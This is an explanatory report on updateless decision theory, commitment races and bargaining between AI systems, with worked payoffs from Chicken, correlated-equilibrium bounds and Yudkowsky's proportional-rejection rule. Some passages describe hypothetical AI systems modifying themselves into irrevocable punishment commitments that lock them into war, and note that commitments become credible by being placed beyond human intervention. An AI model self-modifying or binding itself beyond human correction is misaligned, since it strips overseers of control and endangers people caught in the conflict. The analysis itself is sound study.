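# Can updateless decision procedures prevent conflict between AI systems with different priors?

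## Updateless choice, priors and the game of Chicken

Updateless decision theory is a family of proposals about rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it chooses the overall rule of conduct that looked best from its starting point, then does what that rule prescribes, even when later knowledge makes the prescribed act look like a loss. The idea took shape in 2009, in online discussions about how an artificial intelligence should make decisions. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid costly fights with each other because they will reason this way. Others reply that two updateless agents may start from different probabilities, and that each may then bind itself to a demand the other will not accept.

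An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it starts with, including its probabilities for what other agents will do. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. A choice can be judged *ex ante*, before the uncertainty resolves, or *ex post*, by what happened. For example, fire insurance can be a good purchase ex ante but a waste of money ex post if the house never burns down. An *updateful* agent revises its beliefs as it learns and then picks the act that looks best. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, whatever it has since learned.

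### Counterfactual mugging

The standard illustration comes from Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A perfectly honest being called Omega, which can predict what the agent would do in situations that never arise, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent hears of the arrangement only once the coin has landed, so it has had no chance to promise anything beforehand. (Nesov's own version swaps the faces of the coin and offers a prize of $10,000.)

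Suppose the coin has landed heads. An updateful agent now gives heads a probability of 1. Paying would cost it $100 and refusing would cost it nothing, so it refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1000 = $450, and a policy of refusing was worth $0, so the agent would have signed a binding contract to pay. Its preferences over outcomes have not changed, but it now evaluates paying differently because it no longer gives any weight to the tails branch.

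The updateless agent still gives each branch a weight of one half, as its prior does, and it pays without needing a contract. This policy is better by $450 ex ante, but ex post, if the coin landed heads, the agent is $100 poorer and will never see a return. Much of the later dispute over conflict is about whether the ex ante or the ex post evaluation should guide an agent. Omega does not need to be infallible. If it is equally reliable about payers and refusers, these stakes favour paying whenever its predictions are right more than 55% of the time.

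The discussion under Nesov's post showed how much the answer depends on the prior. One reader imagined a rival being that asks for nothing and gives the large prize to exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. Another reader then compared the two policies. If p is the prior probability of meeting the rival, then with the sums above, paying is worth $450 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $1000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent with a prior of 10% therefore pays Omega, while one with a prior of 50% refuses, even when it is standing in front of Omega and knows that the rival is nowhere near. The two agents have the same goals, decision theory and knowledge of where they are, but they act differently because their priors differ.

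### Origins, and what an updateless agent learns

The theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes an AI's decision algorithm that has access to its own source code and to a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input. He models the world as a program that runs this algorithm as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. In the coin case, one of those places is inside Omega's prediction, which is why the answer on heads affects the payoff on tails. The algorithm considers each possible output, works out how the program would run if the algorithm returned that output, and returns the one with the highest expected utility. This requires beliefs about what computations will yield, rather than about observable facts. Dai left this problem of logical uncertainty open and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the probabilities.

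Nowhere in the procedure does the algorithm cross off the possibilities its data rule out and rescale the rest, which is what updating means. Dai's first version still chose an output separately for each input. That caused trouble where two identical agents receive different inputs and do well only if they give different outputs, since neither can settle its own part without the other's, and a follow-up post of February 2010 moved the choice to whole policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the result out formally. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

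EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the ways E in which the world might unfold, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the value of E. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest total before it receives any input. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X).

Despite the name, an updateless agent can respond to evidence. The input X appears in the formula, and a good policy will usually depend on it. Dai gave the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI must state the probability that the next ball is red, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy answers 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent that updates in the ordinary way would give the same answers, but the updateless algorithm only chose a policy and never updated.

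Updateless and updateful choice agree in the urn case because what the agent earns after each observation depends only on what it does after that observation. Whenever this holds, the ex ante value of a policy is a sum with a separate term for each observation, so the agent maximises the whole by picking the best act for each observation separately, as updating recommends. The two can differ when an act in one situation affects the payoff in another. Omega creates such a link by predicting what the agent would do, and so does any rival, negotiating partner or enemy that tries to work out in advance how the agent would respond.

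### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Two older decision theories dominate academic philosophy. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probability of an outcome must depend on the act causally, not just evidentially. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. In their usual forms both theories are updateful, and an agent following either one refuses Omega once the coin has landed heads.

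Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third standard and named Dai's work among its forerunners. Their agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, counting the effects everywhere that procedure runs or someone has modelled it accurately. They tested the idea on a case with two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave A behind. Under causal and evidential decision theory, an agent that sees both boxes full takes both. Under functional decision theory it leaves the $1000, because agents disposed to take both almost never find B full. The version in the paper compares single acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer one that compares policies, which is close to Dai's theory. They note that the difference matters in some problems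 with several agents.

Many philosophers reject the verdict. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* presents the opposing view that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1000 more, even though nearly everyone who reasons this way leaves with only $1000. The two sides disagree about whether to assess the agent's act or the disposition behind it. Conflict between AI systems does not depend on which side is right, because a system may behave updatelessly whether or not philosophers approve, and its opponents are affected by how it behaves.

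### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. Each driver's best outcome is to dare while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is that both dare. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **A dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

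The values 0, −1 and −10 come from *Open-minded updatelessness* by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. The −0.5 for mutual swerving could be any value between 0 and −1 without changing the order of preferences.

Macé and colleagues use the game to show both the appeal and the risk of updateless choice. In their version, one driver, the predictor, perfectly foresees how the other driver, Alice, will respond to each move, and then moves first. An updateful Alice who sees the predictor dare will swerve, since −1 is better than −10, so the predictor dares. An updateless Alice can adopt the policy of daring no matter what she sees. The predictor foresees this and swerves, and Alice gets 0.

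The other driver might instead be a "crazy" type that dares no matter what. Alice's prior gives this type probability c. Always daring then has an expected payoff of −10c for her, since she gets 0 against the normal predictor and −10 against the crazy type. Swerving whenever she sees the other driver dare has a payoff of −1, because both types will then dare. She therefore does better to dare if c is below 1/10 and to swerve if it is above. At c = 0.05, for example, always daring has an expected payoff of −0.5. If this Alice does meet the crazy type, she sees it dare and can infer its type, since a normal predictor would have swerved. An updateful agent would then swerve. Alice dares and takes the −10, because she follows the policy that was best under her prior, which gave this case a probability of 5%.

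### Bargaining problems and Prisoner's Dilemmas

Discussions of cooperation between AI systems often begin with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two players each receive $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get $1,000 each, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. A conditional commitment, meaning a binding promise whose content depends on what the other side does or has committed to, can make mutual cooperation possible. If each side binds itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, neither gains by defecting.

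Chicken is difficult for a different reason: the two players prefer different Pareto-efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes that can't be improved for one player without making the other worse off. Every outcome except the crash is Pareto-efficient, but A wants B alone to swerve and B wants the reverse. Such situations are called *bargaining problems*. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has a lopsided outcome that each player would like best, but a player can protect itself against the other's favourite by defecting, which secures at least $1000. A driver in Chicken whose opponent drives straight has no such protection, because it loses 1 by swerving and 10 by driving straight.

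Conditional promises help less in Chicken for the same reason. A can bind itself to swerve if and only if B does, and B will then swerve too if it has made no commitment. But B could instead bind itself to dare whatever A does, which earns B its best payoff, 0, if A is uncommitted. If each makes the promise it prefers, both dare. This is the worst possible outcome in Chicken, whereas the corresponding mismatch in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a conditional cooperator facing an unconditional defector, leaves both with the $1000 they would have had anyway.

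### Three ways in which two agents can differ

The claim that two AI systems "reason differently" can mean several things, and the arguments about conflict need them kept apart.

The systems may differ in their beliefs about the world, such as how destructive a fight would be or who would win it. In Chicken, these beliefs affect the payoffs. An agent convinced that it would come through a crash fairly well might assign a crash a payoff of −2, while its opponent assigns it −10.

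They may also differ in their beliefs about each other's policies. Suppose that neither driver can see the other's move, and that one of them thinks the other will dare with probability q. Its expected payoff is −10q from daring and −0.5 − 0.5q from swerving, so daring looks better only when q is below 1/19, or about 5%. For the agent that expects a payoff of only −2 from a crash, daring looks better whenever q is below one third. Two systems can agree on every physical fact and still fall on opposite sides of such a threshold because they expect to meet different kinds of agents.

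Finally, they may follow different decision theories. If an updateful Alice and an updateless Alice have the same prior, with c at 0.05, and each sees her opponent dare, the updateful Alice swerves and the updateless Alice does not. Agents who share a decision theory can still disagree on probabilities, as the two updateless agents who answered Omega differently did.

A prior covers beliefs about both the world and an opponent's policy. An agent usually gains by letting its policy respond to observations about the world, as in the urn example. Responding to observations about an opponent's policy is riskier, because an opponent that expects Alice to give way when she sees it dare has a reason to dare. Each agent may therefore gain by committing before the other does, and so commit while it still knows little. This situation is known as a commitment race.

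## The case that updateless agents with different priors can end in conflict

A commitment race can end in a crash even when neither agent wants a fight and both can make any promise they like. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An agent whose demand depends on the other side's demand gives the other side a reason to ask for more.
2. By its own estimate, an agent may therefore do better to fix its demand without regard to the other's, although this risks a clash.
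3. If both agents do this, neither responds to the other, and each chooses its demand on the strength of its prior alone.
4. Nothing guarantees that the two priors fit together.

If all four premises hold, two updateless agents can each follow the best policy under its own prior and together demand more than there is to share. The first two premises concern incentives, and small examples are enough to test them. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which concerns what capable agents are like.

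### Bargaining between agents that can bind themselves

People and states often fight because one side hides its strength or cannot make a promise that the other will believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of Russia, which could not credibly promise Germany that it would not expand its influence, and so left Germany with fewer alternatives to conflict. Giving AI agents a way to bind themselves would be a natural remedy. But the paper warns that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents. It also warns of what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race, in which different parties may bind themselves to incompatible things.

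Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes a model that excludes both of the familiar causes of conflict. Its two agents, Alice and Bob, have no private information, and everyone can verify their commitments. They want the same resource, such as a stock of computing capacity. Each chooses a *program*, a bargaining procedure written as code that can take the other side's code into account. One such program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two disagree. Bargaining begins once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. If their demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If not, each does what it committed to do if bargaining failed, which may be to attack.

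Before this point, an agent can bind itself to all or part of a program, or it can spend the time thinking and preparing. It can also open or close the channels through which it would learn the other agent's commitments. DiGiovanni treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as another such commitment. He does not assume that the agents choose simultaneously or have accurate beliefs about each other.

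Each agent could promise to adjust its demand to the other's, so it is not obvious why such agents would ever clash. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni answers this by going through the ways Bob might try to make the demands compatible.

### Looking at the other program first

Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that both agents trust. Bob could then avoid conflict by reading it before he fixes his own and choosing a compatible demand. But Alice's program can behave differently depending on whether Bob looked. She may reason that if he looked, he probably did so to adapt to her demands and is therefore likely to concede. This gives her an incentive to include a clause that raises her demand if Bob read her program before committing. Bob can foresee that looking would avoid a fight but may well get him a worse deal. Committing without looking risks a fight, but gets him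 a better deal if Alice's program turns out to be accommodating. The better choice depends on his values, his tolerance for risk and his beliefs about how a fight would go.

Alice can get the same result in other ways. If she can detect directly whether Bob adapts to her demands, she can make her own demand depend on that instead of on whether he looked, which is a cruder sign. If she can't make her demand conditional, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Bob has visited it. An updateless Bob could read the server and then act as though he had not, so he has to decide whether his policy should respond to what he reads. A policy that responds gives Alice the same opportunity as before.

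We can use the payoffs of Chicken to calculate how strong Bob's suspicion has to be. Suppose he assigns probability q to Alice's program swerving against an opponent who has not looked, and probability r to it containing a clause that makes it dare against anyone who has looked. Suppose also that whether the program contains this clause is independent of what it would otherwise do.

| Bob's choice | His expected payoff |
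|---|---|
| Look, then make the best reply | −1 + (1 − r)q |
| Do not look, and swerve | −1 + 0.5q |
| Do not look, and dare | −10(1 − q) |

If r is zero, looking is never worse than the alternatives. If r is above one half, Bob should not look. In between, the best choice also depends on q, his confidence that Alice will give way. At r = 0.2, looking is best unless q is above about 0.978, in which case Bob should dare without looking. So a modest fear of the clause leads Bob to dare without looking only if he is already very confident that Alice will give way. Even a strong fear of the clause does not by itself make Bob dangerous, since he may decline to look and then swerve.

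Bob might try to deter Alice by committing to fight any program that penalises looking. This works only if Alice learns of his commitment before she chooses her own program. To learn of it, she would have to look at what he has done, and she has the same reason to avoid looking as he does.

### Backing down when the demands clash

Bob might instead choose his program blind but have it start with an ordinary demand and lower that demand if it is incompatible with Alice's. DiGiovanni points out that Alice can respond as before. She has an incentive to add a clause that raises her demand against any program that lowers its own when the two clash.

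Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and Bob's program demands 60 but falls back to 40 if their demands clash. If Alice would have asked for 40 against a fixed demand of 60, she can now ask for 60, because she can read in Bob's code that he will settle for 40. The fallback protects Bob from a fight but leaves him with 20 fewer units against an opponent who would have given way. If he thinks such opponents are common enough, he will leave the fallback out.

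This fallback is exploitable because it rewards an opponent for asking for more. A program can avoid the problem by refusing to renegotiate with counterparts that raised their demands because it was willing to renegotiate. Such programs can reduce the damage from a clash, but they do not settle who gets what. Alice and Bob might also hope that their decision procedures are similar enough for one's restraint to ensure the other's, but that depends on how alike capable agents turn out to be.

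### Two drivers who do not look

If Alice and Bob both fix their demands without regard to the other's, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, because each chooses as though the other's move were hidden. This is true even if one committed years before the other, or if either could have read the other's code.

As calculated earlier, daring is then the better choice only if the other driver dares with probability below 1/19, so the probability q that the other swerves must exceed 18/19, or about 0.947.

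Suppose each driver's prior gives 0.97 to the other swerving. Each then expects −0.3 from daring and about −0.52 from swerving, so both dare, and each gets −10. Both calculated correctly and chose the better policy by their own priors, and an updateless driver will stick to that policy even if it sees the other car coming straight at it.

The worse a crash would be, the higher the threshold. If each driver lost 100 in a crash, daring would be better only above about 0.995. But no finite loss makes daring irrational for a driver who is sufficiently sure of the other's response.

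Philosophers knew a version of this problem well before anyone applied it to AI. Allan Gibbard's reply to Edward McClennen, *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), discusses the rule of acting as if one chose first and the opponent then observed the choice and responded. Gibbard noted that if both drivers in Chicken think this way, they die in a head-on crash. Each driver acts as if the opponent will swerve in response to daring and dare in response to swerving. Daring then gets 0 and swerving gets −1, so the rule always recommends daring. The standard test in game theory holds the opponent's choice fixed while comparing the alternatives. Both daring and swerving pass that test, since each is the best response to the other.

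Gibbard traced the faulty rule to a confusion between two kinds of conditional. A driver who believes that both sides will work out the rational move can accept that "if I am going to dare, he expects me to dare". It does not follow that if the driver were to dare, the other would have expected it. Gibbard compared the driver to someone reliable at arithmetic who is owed prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect only by giving the right total. Before working out the sum, this person can accept that "if I am going to answer $130, then $130 is correct", but that gives them no reason to answer $130.

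An updateless agent need not be making this confusion. If its opponent does read its program and respond, then a different program would have received a different response, and the second kind of conditional is true. An agent with a prior of 0.97 may believe that its opponent very probably responds in this way. When two such agents meet, both beliefs are wrong. DiGiovanni rejects the explanation that an agent "reasons as if he moves first", because it does not say why the agent would expect good results from doing so. He prefers an explanation that refers only to what each agent believes about how the other's program will respond.

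Better prediction does not always help. Gibbard describes two robots playing a clapping game in which one tries to put forward the same foot as the other, and the other tries to avoid a match. Each can see the other's program. If both could predict each other in time to respond, one would secure a match and the other would prevent it. That is impossible, so at least one must fail to predict its opponent. Chicken differs because both drivers respond well to each other when one dares and the other swerves, but the example still shows that an agent with access to its opponent's code may be unable to predict what the opponent will do.

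### What a common prior would rule out

The two drivers above cannot have had the same prior. If A's prior leads A to dare in every case, a B with the same prior would know this and assign zero probability to A swerving. A theorem from game theory lets us work out how much a shared prior would help.

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) models the world as a set of possible states. Each state specifies everything any player might be uncertain about, including every player's action. Each player starts with a prior over these states, learns something about which one is actual, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given what they have learned. If all players do this in every state and share the same prior, their actions form a *correlated equilibrium*.

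One can picture a referee who draws a pair of moves from a lottery whose odds everybody knows, then privately tells each driver which move to make. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if neither driver can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. In Aumann's version of Chicken, the players get 6 each if both give way and nothing if neither does and they crash. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. A lottery that gives a probability of one third to every outcome except the crash is a correlated equilibrium of this game. Each player's expected payoff is 5, compared with 4⅔ in the equilibrium where they randomise independently. In the theorem, the players' own information takes the place of the referee's private instructions.

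For the game in this report's table, let b be the probability that only B dares, c the probability that only A dares, and d the probability of a crash. Consider A when it has been led to dare. B swerves in a share of these cases proportional to c, and dares in a share proportional to d. Daring must be at least as good for A as swerving would be:

−10d ≥ −0.5c − d, and so c ≥ 18d.

The same reasoning for B gives b ≥ 18d. Each one-sided outcome must be at least 18 times as likely as the crash. Since all the probabilities sum to 1,

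1 ≥ b + c + d ≥ 37d,

and the probability of a crash is at most 1/37, or about 2.7%. A lottery that puts 18/37 on each one-sided outcome and 1/37 on the crash reaches this limit exactly. Drivers who randomise independently in equilibrium do much better on this score: each dares with probability 1/19, and they crash once in 361 games.

Aumann's players are updateful, but he defines correlated equilibrium by comparing whole policies ex ante. The bound therefore also covers updateless drivers, provided that neither driver's policy influences the other's move. If the drivers choose programs that respond to each other, a looser bound applies. A driver that always swerves is guaranteed at least −1, so with a shared prior the two drivers' expected payoffs must sum to at least −2. Their payoffs sum to −20 in a crash and −1 in every other outcome, so the expected sum is −1 − 19d, and d can be at most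 1/19.

Both bounds limit the probability of a crash under the drivers' shared prior. They limit the actual crash rate only if that prior is accurate. Two agents that inherit the same inaccurate prior could crash more often than either expects.

When the priors differ, even this limited protection disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* explains that rational choice in every state leads to a correlated equilibrium, and that a common prior makes that equilibrium objective. Without a common prior, A's rationality requires only that c be at least 18 times d by A's probabilities, and B's requires only that b be at least 18 times d by B's. The derivation added b, c and d, which makes sense only if they come from a single distribution. With separate priors, A can give 0.97 to the outcome in which only A dares, B can give 0.97 to the outcome in which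 only B dares, and each can give the remaining 0.03 to the crash. Both conditions hold, yet both drivers dare and crash every time.

Knowing each other's priors doesn't help the drivers either. A might think it very likely that B will find out about A's commitment in time and give way, while B thinks the same about A. Each can know that the other holds this view and think it is mistaken. Aumann argues that in his model the players' priors must be common knowledge, whether or not they are the same.

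He also shows that rationality constrains players very little without a common prior. In one of his examples, a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, both players can expect to win 3. In any two-player game without weakly dominated moves (moves that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), different priors can let both players expect nearly the highest payoff in the game. In Chicken, this would mean that both drivers expect almost 0 from daring. Aumann took this result as a reason for economists to keep the common prior, and he held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. The same result makes it hard to rely on updateless agents to avoid conflict, because rationality alone does not rule out the crash.

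### Updateful and updateless opponents

An agent's outcome in Chicken depends on the kind of opponent it meets. The table assumes that an updateful agent learns of the other agent's commitment or move before acting, unless the updateful agent moves first.

| Pairing | What decides the outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful and updateful | Which of them moves first | 0 for the first, −1 for the second |
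| Updateless and updateful | The updateful agent adapts to the other's policy | 0 for the updateless agent, −1 for the updateful one |
| Updateless and updateless | Whether each prior gives the other's swerving more than 18/19 | −10 each if both do; 0 and −1 if only one does; −0.5 each if neither does |

Two updateful agents can also crash if neither learns anything about the other before it acts. Information helps them avoid this, because an agent that sees the other dare will swerve. But the agent that swerves loses 1 by being second, and next time it would rather be first. It therefore has a reason to change itself into an agent that no longer responds to what it sees, so updateful agents can end up in the third row of the table.

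An updateless agent tends to get its way against an updateful opponent. It can bully the opponent by committing to dare, or make itself immune to bullying by refusing to respond to threats. Both strategies require the opponent to believe that the agent will follow through. An agent that updates in nearly all of its everyday decisions may find it hard to convince others that it won't update this time, and if the opponent doubts it and dares, both crash.

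The advantage disappears when both agents are updateless. Updateless choice works well within a single agent because all the situations it might face are branches of one prior. The agent on heads can pay Omega for the benefit of the agent on tails, since both assign the same weights to the two branches. Two separate agents have no such common prior. Each chooses from a prior that it regards as neutral, but the two priors differ, and both agents have set aside the experience that might have brought their expectations into line. A difference in priors does not always do harm, however. In the third row, two agents with priors of 0.6 and 0.9 disagree considerably, yet both swerve and get −0.5. A crash requires both agents to be optimistic about the other's willingness to yield.

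### Racing to commit, and two standards of fairness

An agent is first in a commitment race if the other side takes its commitment as given when making its own choice. It can be first even if it commits later in time, as long as its opponent predicted the commitment and adapted to it.

For the same reason, an agent can put itself at a disadvantage just by thinking. It can infer something about what an opponent is likely to do from general game theory, and more from a rough mental model of that opponent. If it concludes that the opponent is certain to dare, and its policy responds to such conclusions, it will swerve. The opponent may foresee this and dare because of it. An agent that notices the danger early has a reason to commit before it has finished thinking. This is a problem of logical uncertainty, because the agent is avoiding the results of its own reasoning, which it can reach without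 any new observation.

Agents also have a strong reason to wait, because an agent that knows more can choose a better policy. Two agents would generally be better off if both took their time, but each gains by committing before the other, so both are pushed to hurry. Haste matters more for an updateless agent than for an updateful one, because the updateless agent has to choose a rule for every situation it might meet, which is much harder than choosing a single act. The race therefore makes the decision more complicated and leaves less time for it. Some of the resulting mistakes come from possibilities the agent had never thought of, and these mistakes may be easier to fix than a simple difference in probabilities.

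An early example of such a race involves two AI systems with no wish to bully anybody. Both think about game theory, see that agents which give in to threats invite more of them, and modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. However, they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above what the Nash bargaining solution would grant, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, each finds the other's demand excessive, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

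Both solutions are well-known rules for dividing gains fairly. The Nash solution picks the division for which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. These rules can lead to different divisions. Suppose two systems, A and B, are dividing 100 units of computing capacity. Each unit is worth the same to both, but B cannot use more than 50, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution gives 50 units to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 units to A and 33 to B, because A could use all 100 units and B only 50.

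If A holds the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B holds the Nash standard, A asks for 67 units and B for 50. Their demands total 117 units when only 100 are available, and each regards the other as a bully. If they held the opposite standards, A would ask for 50 and B for 33, leaving 17 units unclaimed. Each system applies a rule that would give it the other's share if they swapped positions, so neither is greedy in the ordinary sense.

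This is a problem for the proposal that agents should demand what is fair and refuse anything worse. The proposal prevents conflict if all agents share the same idea of fairness, or if those who disagree will adjust. An agent could reduce the conflict by refusing slightly unfair demands only some of the time, but the two systems in the example had committed to a harsher policy before they knew that another standard of fairness was in use.

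### How much conflict to expect

None of this implies that conflict between capable agents is likely. DiGiovanni claims only that agents' ability to make conditional commitments does not guarantee compatible demands. He thinks the stronger claims, that incompatible demands are inevitable or that they are rational, are both false.

In Chicken, too, frequent crashes would require many drivers to be badly wrong about each other. To dare, a driver must be more than 94.7% confident that the other will swerve, and a crash requires both drivers to be that confident. In a large population of drivers who meet at random and whose beliefs match how often others dare, the share who dare would settle at about one in 19, because swerving is the better policy when more than that dare and daring is better when fewer do. About one meeting in 361 would then end in a crash.

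The agents' priors could be wrong, because high-stakes bargaining between powerful AI systems may be rare and unlike anything the systems have met before. An agent that avoids learning about its opponent also gives up one way of correcting its beliefs. But neither point shows that the errors would tend towards overconfidence. An agent that was too pessimistic about its opponents would concede too often, which leads to poor bargains rather than conflict.

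Agents that commit blind might also tend to make fair demands. If there are 100 units to divide, a demand for 50 is compatible with every opponent that asks for 50 or less, whereas a demand for 80 is compatible only with opponents that will settle for 20. Suppose that every opponent asks for either 50 or 20. An agent that asks for 50 is then sure to get it. It can expect to do better by asking for 80 only if it believes that more than 62.5% of its opponents ask for 20, assuming that a failed bargain does no harm beyond the lost units. If a failed bargain leads to a fight that is as bad as losing 100 units, the figure rises to about 83%.

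## The case that capable agents would avoid the conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, expects highly capable agents to avoid these conflicts. He gave his reasons in replies to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had described the commitment race, and Martín Soto, who had argued that updateless agents with different priors can fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky argues that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, that committing to an unfair demand helps only against agents that give in to it, and that two minds that can reason about each other should be able to find something better than an outcome they both hate.

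### Learning without giving way

In the bargaining model above, Bob hesitates to read Alice's program because reading it might leave him worse off. Yudkowsky does not consider this updateless behaviour. An updateless agent responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Bob can therefore read Alice's demand and still ignore it if his earlier self would have wanted that, and he can use the information in cases where responding to it helps.

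Yudkowsky allows one exception, an agent that punishes others just for having learned something, but he thinks such an agent should end up worse off for it. Alice's clause against anyone who looks at her program is an example. The clause benefits her only if those who look tend to give way. If Bob looks and still insists on half, the clause leads to a fight.

Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but he worries about an earlier choice, in which the agent's prior has to determine which observations its later acts will depend on. If Bob's policy is to adapt to Alice's demand, he does well if she would have been stubborn anyway and badly if she became stubborn because he adapts. Soto argues that no rule makes this choice correctly for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose differently and clash. The updateless Alice who met the "crazy" driver had all the information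 she needed and still took the −10 payoff.

### Proportional rejection

Yudkowsky's second claim comes with a rule for responding to unfair demands. The usual illustration is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

*Ultimatum Game*, a reference page that sets out the rule, first explains why two simpler policies fail. If the responder accepts every offer, a proposer who foresees this will offer $1. If it refuses everything below its idea of a fair share, two agents whose ideas differ by a single cent will get nothing. Yudkowsky's rule lies between the two:

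1. The responder works out what division it considers fair, say $5 each.
2. It accepts any proposal that leaves the proposer with $5 or less.
3. If the proposer demands more than $5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below $5 divided by the demand.

If the proposer demands $6, for example, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer's expected gain is just under $5 ($6 × 5/6). The proposer would have done slightly better by asking for $5.

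| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $7 | just under 71% | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

Without the small reduction, the proposer would have no reason to prefer the fair division. The reduction grows with the demand, so a greedier proposer loses slightly more. Harsher rules would also deter greed, but they waste more because the responder rejects more offers. For example, if the responder accepted each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, the proposer would still do best by offering half, but an offer of $4 would succeed only 40% of the time.

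An updateful responder cannot follow this rule without a binding commitment. Once the proposer has demanded $6, refusing means giving up $4 for nothing. Under the usual forms of causal and evidential decision theory, the responder should accept even $1. An updateless responder can refuse, because its policy affects what proposers ask for.

Committing early does not help the proposer either. If it committed years ago to demanding $6, the responder still accepts with a probability just under 5/6. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, argues that when an agent learns of a demand need not affect its decision. If everyone expects agents to decide this way, nobody gains by committing first, so there is no reason to enter a commitment race. Yudkowsky says that these races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that appears to be committed.

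The rule has to be applied carefully when the proposer can make more than one offer. Suppose the responder accepts a demand for $9 half the time, and the proposer follows each refusal with an offer of an even split. The proposer then averages $7 and the responder $3. Samin suggests refusing all the early offers and applying the rule only to the last one. A reader pointed out that a proposer may have an honest reason to improve an offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth, and that the responder can't always tell this from a bargaining trick.

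### When the two sides disagree about fairness

Suppose each side honestly believes it deserves $5.50. The proposer demands $5.50. The responder thinks the proposer's fair share is $4.50, so it accepts with probability just under 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. Roughly 18% of these bargains fail. On average the proposer gets just under $4.50, the responder gets about $3.68, and the remaining $1.82 is lost.

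The losses grow quickly as the disagreement widens. A third of bargains fail if each side thinks it deserves $6, and 57% fail if each thinks it deserves $7. Still, this is much better than certain conflict. Under proportional rejection, the two AI systems that went to war over the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards would fail to agree in a quarter or a third of cases, depending on which made the proposal.

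The proposer who demanded $5.50 could have offered the responder $5.50 instead and been sure of keeping $4.50. But if proposers always met the responder's standard, responders would have a reason to raise it. *Ultimatum Game* therefore applies the same rule to proposers. If someone has designed a robot to refuse anything below $9, a proposer who thinks $5 is fair should offer it $9 no more than 55% of the time.

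Some loss may be unavoidable. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky devised the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always reach a Pareto-efficient outcome while giving agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky aimed to give up as little efficiency as possible while keeping the incentives sound.

The formula does not determine what counts as fair. A responder who thinks it deserves $8 can use it too, and would then accept an even split with a probability just under 2/5. Such a responder is deterred because others will treat its standard as an unfair demand. This deterrent works if most agents settle on the same division because each expects the others to. An agent then loses by claiming either more or less than its share of that division.

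The deterrent also depends on whom the proposer expects to meet. Suppose most responders accept a demand for $7 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some "doves" accept it with probability 90%, which gives the proposer $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, a proposer that cannot tell them apart does better on average by demanding $7 than by demanding $5. A proposer that believes doves are this common will also demand $7, even if they are rarer.

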